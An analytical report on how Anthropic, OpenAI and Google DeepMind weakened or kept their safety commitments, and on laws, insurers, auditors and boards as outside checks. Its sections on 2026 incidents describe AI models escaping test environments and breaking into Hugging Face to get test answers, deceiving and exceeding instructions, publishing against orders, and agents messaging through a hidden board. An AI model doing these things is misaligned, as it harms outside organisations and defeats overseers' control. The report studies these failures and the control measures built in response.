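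Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favorably. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have shown the public that the danger was serious, in a way that a Risk Report can't.

But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it could have either kept the promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in place and used the escape clause. Using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published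 reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that it had still broken a promise people had relied on. Anthropic employees had told critics that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would stop Anthropic from backing out of its commitments. These assurances helped the company recruit people who cared about safety and answer those who thought it should not be building such models.

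Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get a different impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, told critics that staff had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. He also said that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic therefore left the pause commitment in its public policy for at least a year after employees had begun to discuss replacing it.

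Both assessments criticized Anthropic for not campaigning harder for regulation, when it had given the lack of regulation as a reason it could not pause alone. That criticism is weaker now than it was in the spring of 2026. Since June, Anthropic has proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models, and a company that really could not pause alone would want such laws.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

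OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act by itself. With safeguards in place, OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if no rating was critical.

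In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and simplified the risk ratings. It also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

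These conditions are demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies have a similar clause, one careless developer could make the whole industry less careful. Suppose that developer releases a dangerous model. A second company could relax its safeguards while staying slightly stricter than the first, and a third could then do the same in response to the second, with each following its own policy.

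OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version in May 2026. Incidents that summer led it to pause some training and announce a rewrite.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company initially said that if a model approached one of these levels before the protections were ready, it would pause the work or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the level unprotected. In February 2025 it described its security measures as recommendations for the industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made a similar move in 2026, from promises to recommendations for everyone.

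The three companies changed their policies in the same direction within about a year, and all of them referred to what rivals might do. One company's character is therefore unlikely to explain the changes.

### Delays that no rule required

Anthropic has been more cautious in 2026 than its written policy requires. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

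The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model. Its four thresholds that spring covered known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyberattacks only as something to keep assessing, and version 3.0 left them out. Anthropic's leaders therefore restricted the model on their own judgement, and could have lifted the restriction the same way.

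Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is still some of the best evidence that an AI company can withhold a finished product before a catastrophe. The model had produced a long list of real flaws, which made the danger concrete without an accident. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is much harder to demonstrate safely. It is also unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up, or whether a rival had a comparable model ready.

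On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year after its models took unauthorised actions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), but Amodei said no incident had prompted the later delay.

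Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. But Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress because its smaller research projects are continuing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, a real sacrifice that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require.

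The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence against Russell's claim that investors would remove any chief executive who slowed down, at least for a delay this short.

### Erosion or honest repair

The case record for the three companies looks like this:

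| Entry | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted dangers, no disaster | Predicted dangers, no disaster | Predicted dangers, no disaster |
| Gate adopted | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 (internal, could block) | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 (internal, leadership decides) | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 (internal) |
| First documented weakening | Less frequent tests and a wider escape clause, October 2024 | Persuasion removed and clause on rivals added, April 2025 | Security measures made to depend on other companies, February 2025 |
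| Cause of the weakening or survival | Rushed tests; later competition and slow government action | Narrower definition of severe harm; competition | Protection judged ineffective unless others adopt it too |

The lifespans are about 13, 16 and 9 months. Anthropic's gate lasted only 29 months even if one ignores the smaller changes and counts to the end of its pause commitment. BP's and ExxonMobil's reforms each lasted about three years, and the FDA's safety review has lasted at least 54 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI companies, because they publish their revisions, which makes a weakening easy to spot.

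The change arguably meets the definition of erosion, because the hazard remained and had probably grown, while a missing safeguard no longer obliged Anthropic to stop. Anthropic cited competition as one reason for the change, but rivals already existed in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was also concerned that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

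The argument for seeing the rewrite as an honest repair is that the old promise was no longer useful and was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If a company must pause when it declares that a threshold has been crossed, it has a strong reason not to declare it. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had.

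Nine months later, when declaring that it had met a threshold no longer risked a pause, Anthropic was readier to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant as an early warning. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on what it expected from future models. One would expect this change if the pause commitment had been discouraging candour, but the models had also improved a great deal since February, so the change of policy may not be the reason.

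The declaration also shows what the rewrite gave up. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold have security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves and a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to pursue its research goals, keep detailed records and accept an outside review, but doesn't oblige it to stop if it falls short of that recommendation. The outside review has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

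Barkett and colleagues' test is whether a company revises its policy in response to safety findings or to competitors. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Anthropic had learned that its own tests were inconclusive and also feared falling behind. Both readings may be partly right, since they disagree mainly about when the gate lost its force. If Anthropic would once have paused, the gate weakened in 2026. Otherwise, the gate could require affordable safeguards such as classifiers but could never have stopped a model when doing so would have badly hurt the company.

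In either case, the promise lasted only while it was easy to keep. The FDA's reviewers can refuse a drug no matter how much its maker loses, and the maker cannot rewrite the law. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the company's policy after consulting the trustees. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time even though it loses a lot by doing so. Anthropic says it will extend the present delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January 2027, but it will judge that progress itself.

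## What incidents short of catastrophe changed at AI companies

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised foolish business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Families have since sued the company over suicides they blame on GPT-4o, but those lawsuits concern the model's behaviour over a longer period. The update was live for only a few days, so it was closer to a near miss than a disaster.

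OpenAI explained in May 2025 that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some of its users. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because those results looked good. It then changed its launch review so that deception, unreliability and personality problems would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the other results were favourable.

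The lag was about a week, but OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing the model, because it could restore the previous version and a model that flatters everyone is a worse product. The events of 2026 are a better test of whether a near miss can make a company give up something it wants.

### The alert of 27 June 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a more capable model that OpenAI used only for research. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. The accident happened during the kind of testing that companies rely on when deciding whether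 to release a model.

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the evaluation. In late May they saw models getting out of the test environment and let the work continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On 27 June an alert reached on-call staff, who decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In early July the models' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company later conceded it could have responded sooner.

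This looks like normalization of deviance, because staff saw models break the rules, nothing terrible followed, and the work went on. But a few weeks is a short time for a habit to form, and the staff may have had no rule for when to stop. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

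Another group at OpenAI had been more cautious around the same time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which a limited number of employees were trying out. The model took actions that nobody had authorised, in one case publishing a result on a public website after staff had told it to post only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and then restored limited access.

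OpenAI did not apply the safeguards it already used on its products to all its evaluations. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident concludes that those safeguards would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. BP made a similar mistake when it treated the Texas City explosion as a lesson for its refineries but not for its wells.

### Who found the intrusion, and when the public heard

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, according to Capacity's *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026), and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI learned what its models had done only a week after they did it (Fortune, 2026).

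On 20 July OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring employees' access. The next day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The earlier statement may have been accurate, since it concerned employees' use of one model and not evaluations, but it would have left anyone who read it that day too reassured. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their own review.

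OpenAI at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later came to see the intrusion as an alignment failure, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Mowshowitz thought the company still saw the problem as too ordinary. Elmore had predicted this kind of argument over what a warning shot means. In Elmore's imaginary hospitals, nobody could say for months what had caused the deaths, but here both companies knew within days whose models were responsible. That may help explain why OpenAI acted so quickly.

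### The pauses and their cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could resume. On 7 August it said it would slow work on Astra, a model that was not involved in the intrusion but might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing a model's progress for that reason.

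On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

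Automated systems at OpenAI now check what its models do during training and tests, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they check. If the same chips do both jobs, monitoring takes up about a sixth of the total (0.2 ÷ 1.2). A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

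OpenAI also changed what happens after a serious alert. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The August rule instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue after a serious alert, as drug law does for whoever wants to sell a drug.

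It is hard to say how much of this the near miss caused. OpenAI insisted that the measures were not simply a reaction to the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any model with "critical" abilities, so the company may have slowed Astra because of that written rule, without needing an accident to prompt it. The intrusion better explains the new monitoring, which covers training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion.

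### A second escape in September

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra early that month. On 9 September, its head of global affairs promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

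Eleven days later, another research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. The mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The August measures had therefore failed to prevent a second escape within five weeks, but OpenAI reacted very differently this time. In May and June, staff had let an evaluation continue after seeing models leave their test environment. In September, the company stopped some of its most valuable work for eleven days over an escape less serious than the one in July.

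The table lists the lasting rules and systems that OpenAI announced between August and November, leaving out the temporary pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Pause unless staff can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | A training run or a test |
| By 9 September | Alignment test before more employees may use Astra | Wider use by staff |
| 28 September | Guidelines for safety cases | Nothing by themselves |
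| 9 November | Central system for halting research jobs | Any research job in which a model is producing output |
| 18 November | Reviews between research, staff use and release | Use by staff, and release to customers |

The guidelines of 28 September are the weakest of these. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

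The November measures are more concrete. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. If the system breaks down, the models stop too, which directly addresses the failure of 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. A model must also pass a review before employees can use it, and another before customers can.

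Less than six months passed between the first signs in late May and the staged reviews in November. The Navy took less than two months to create SUBSAFE, and Congress took about eight to pass the drug law of 1938, but each was responding to more than 100 deaths.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

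OpenAI had planned to sell a model within weeks but withheld it because of bad safety results, even though competition was close and no catastrophe had happened. This comes close to good evidence against the view that only a disaster makes firms strict.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra should be discounted somewhat as evidence, because OpenAI may have lost little business by it. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). A model that deceives its users and ignores instructions might also have driven customers away. We would learn more from a case in which OpenAI held back a model that customers would have loved.

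In May 2025, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat certain problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch. The decision may show that the company was still following that rule almost 17 months later. But the decision also came eight days after the second escape, when everyone at the company had new reasons to be careful, so the promise may have had little to do with it.

### Who decides

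Staff on call can now stop a training run within minutes, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group only advises them, and a board committee oversees their decisions, but nobody outside the company has to agree. Jackson credited OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

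OpenAI's reviews are closer to NASA's flight readiness reviews than to SUBSAFE, because their outcome depends on who is in charge. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept a bad result in September 2026. It doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed with their safety staff about a more profitable model.

### Anthropic, Meta and outside testers

News of the danger spread quickly between companies, unlike United's warning in 1974. Within about a month of the Hugging Face disclosure, every major AI company had reported cyber incidents of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that models under evaluation had got into the systems of real organisations.

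The companies drew different conclusions. In August Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That was hard to reconcile with the British government's tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count doesn't prove that Anthropic's model was worse, because the institute may have tested it more often or on different tasks.

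Anthropic delayed some of its own training twice in 2026, though no rule required it to. It also said it would admit outside assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Much less is public about what Meta changed.

A company can also tighten its own rules and still have the same accident at a supplier. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a firm that tests its models for hacking ability, had misconfigured one test environment, which let the models reach the public internet.

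### Whether the changes will last

The August rules were less than four months old in early December 2026, so nobody can yet estimate how long they will last. Minor accidents in the coal mines made little lasting difference, which is some reason for pessimism.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing GPT-6 Astra, then began selling the model about a month later. Its engineers may have finished the safeguards quickly, so that the delay was no longer than necessary. Or OpenAI may have been unwilling to wait much longer in any case because it was in a close race. The largest training run would be a better test, because OpenAI said it needed more evidence of alignment before going ahead and set no date.

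Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI now looks for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, responsibility lies with senior staff in existing teams. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

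The Next Web points out that this arrangement could be an improvement, because a central team can end up recording warnings without acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. But those specialists may also find it harder to object to a launch their colleagues are working towards, as safety staff did at NASA and Boeing. Much depends on whether Jain can protect them. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came about two months after the reported change, so OpenAI has acted on bad safety results at least once since the reorganisation.

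## Laws, insurers, auditors and pacts as substitutes for a disaster

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026 under rules that they could rewrite. The FDA's reviewers have kept their power for decades because a statute gives it to them. AI companies could come under similar outside pressure without a disaster. A law could forbid a release, an insurer could refuse to cover it, an auditor could reveal that the company had skipped its tests, or rivals could agree to delay their releases together.

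### What the laws can stop

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of that year. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act.

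| | Report serious incidents | Outside audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Every year from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

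Under the state laws, a company that follows its published framework and reports incidents on time does not need permission to release a model. In Europe, a company that signs the code promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company makes that judgement itself. The Commission, which has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, can order a company to withdraw a model after its release. This is closer to American car regulation than to American drug regulation.

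California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to outweigh a few weeks' lead over a rival. The maximum European fine is generally 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

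When a law enforces a company's own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code, and California can penalize the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, compared the framework with the older *Preparedness Framework*. The new document leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical abilities in biology, hacking or AI research. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers models released to customers.

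OpenAI has not abandoned the older promises, and it slowed work on Astra in August 2026 in line with them. But the law backs the weaker document.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting rules

Six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that none of the three state laws would have required a report of the incident. Bailey gave no legal argument. The claim was true in July 2026 for New York and Illinois, because their laws were not yet in force. For California, whether it is true depends on how the statute defines a critical safety incident.

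The statute lists four kinds of incident. Two require a death or injury, one caused by somebody tampering with or stealing a model's weights and the other by a developer losing control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

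The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply. But the decoys Hugging Face found seem to have been meant to deceive Hugging Face, and OpenAI could argue that its models evaded its controls without deceiving anyone at OpenAI. Bailey is therefore probably right about California, though a regulator could reasonably disagree.

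This gap did little harm in July because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, but it matters more for an earlier incident. Not For Private Gain recounts that a team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board. The team did not understand its significance. Nobody outside the company could have seen this near miss, and OpenAI was free to keep it private because the law mostly applies only after someone is injured. The European code comes closer to covering such events, since it calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

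### Bills that would let the government refuse

Several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but they wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models as well (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals has become law. If Congress passed the override without the power to block models, AI companies could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

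Anthropic circulated its own draft of an AI safety bill. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

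The draft required the government to prove the danger to a court, which Frances Kelsey could not have done for thalidomide in 1960. If the government could block a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, the power would serve more for emergencies than for routine review before release. It would do little about a model whose danger was serious but uncertain, which is how Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

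### Liability and insurance

The Senate draft's duty of care would let courts penalise a careless company after an accident. The threat of such a penalty makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The leading AI companies can now lose a great deal. Not For Private Gain values the OpenAI nonprofit's shares alone at close to $200 billion. But most of that value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, and a disaster could destroy it long before a court awarded damages.

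In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen when a small accident shows that the company was risking one. Suppose a careless practice has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with $90 billion of damage beyond what the company could pay. The expected unpaid loss is $9 million. The court would divide this by the 10 per cent chance of the small accident and add the result, $90 million, to the damages for that accident.

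This would make near misses expensive, which a company needs if it is to learn from them. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can. A company would also have a stronger motive to hide its near misses.

Insurers could press a company sooner by charging more or refusing cover before a release, but many have been trying to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. A few specialist firms do sell cover for AI failures.

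Insurers have reason to be wary because they have almost no past losses to work from, a model can change within weeks of an inspection, and many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, the bill will almost certainly stay below $130 million. But if all the businesses use one model and a single fault hits them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing and once in a hundred years will owe $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money available.

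Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI. A clear exclusion could be better for safety than a policy that doesn't mention AI, because an insurer that doesn't know it is covering a risk won't inspect for it. They also recommend that governments buy AI only from frontier companies with insurance that explicitly covers it. Insurers would then have customers who had to accept an inspection. Two of the paper's authors work for an insurer that sells such cover. There is no public case of an insurer delaying a frontier model.

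### Auditors and embedded assessors

An insurer or a court needs somebody to find out what a company actually does. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a company's security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. They grade audits by how much confidence they provide:

- at level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them;
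- at level 2, their goal for the leading companies in the near term, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole;
- levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

An audit can also go out of date within days, so the paper recommends that findings lapse when the facts behind them change. It recommends limiting auditors' movement to and from AI companies and finding alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. A separate body would "audit the auditors" and could withdraw their accreditation. Even with these measures, a failed audit would stop a release only if a law prohibited the release, or if an insurer or government buyer refused to deal with the company.

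Embedded assessors, a newer idea, work inside a company for a time and see what its own staff see. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit some with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. That month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate problems.

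OpenAI signed up its first four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower than GovAI recommended. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by its staff of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it.

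Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, though they may not know what was left out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a model.

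The episode is a fair test of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", his argument that competition can also improve safety because companies compete for staff. When someone turns down a rival to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the rival which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says the rival usually takes an interest after a few such messages. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's pledge, and independent experts are now inside OpenAI as a result, although it copied the access less fully than the announcement.

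### Boards and trustees

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. They also kept a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model.

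The committee has used some of this power. Not For Private Gain quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Kolter said nobody had resisted. These are the clearest known cases of a body other than management delaying an AI model, although the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost.

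The committee's independence is limited, a weakness similar to that of NASA's safety office. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. By September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to add a second director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI had not yet named one. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the escapes before the Hugging Face intrusion.

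Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors and can request outside reviews of Risk Reports. It has more influence over who makes decisions than over the decisions themselves. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it mentioned no veto over individual models and said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the trustees delaying a model.

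Committees and trustees can resist an executive who wants to hurry, but they have no power to make a rival wait. If directors believe a delay would only let a less careful company take the lead, they may approve a risky release even though their sole duty is to the mission.

### Agreements to wait together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports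 their argument that no company or country can slow development alone.

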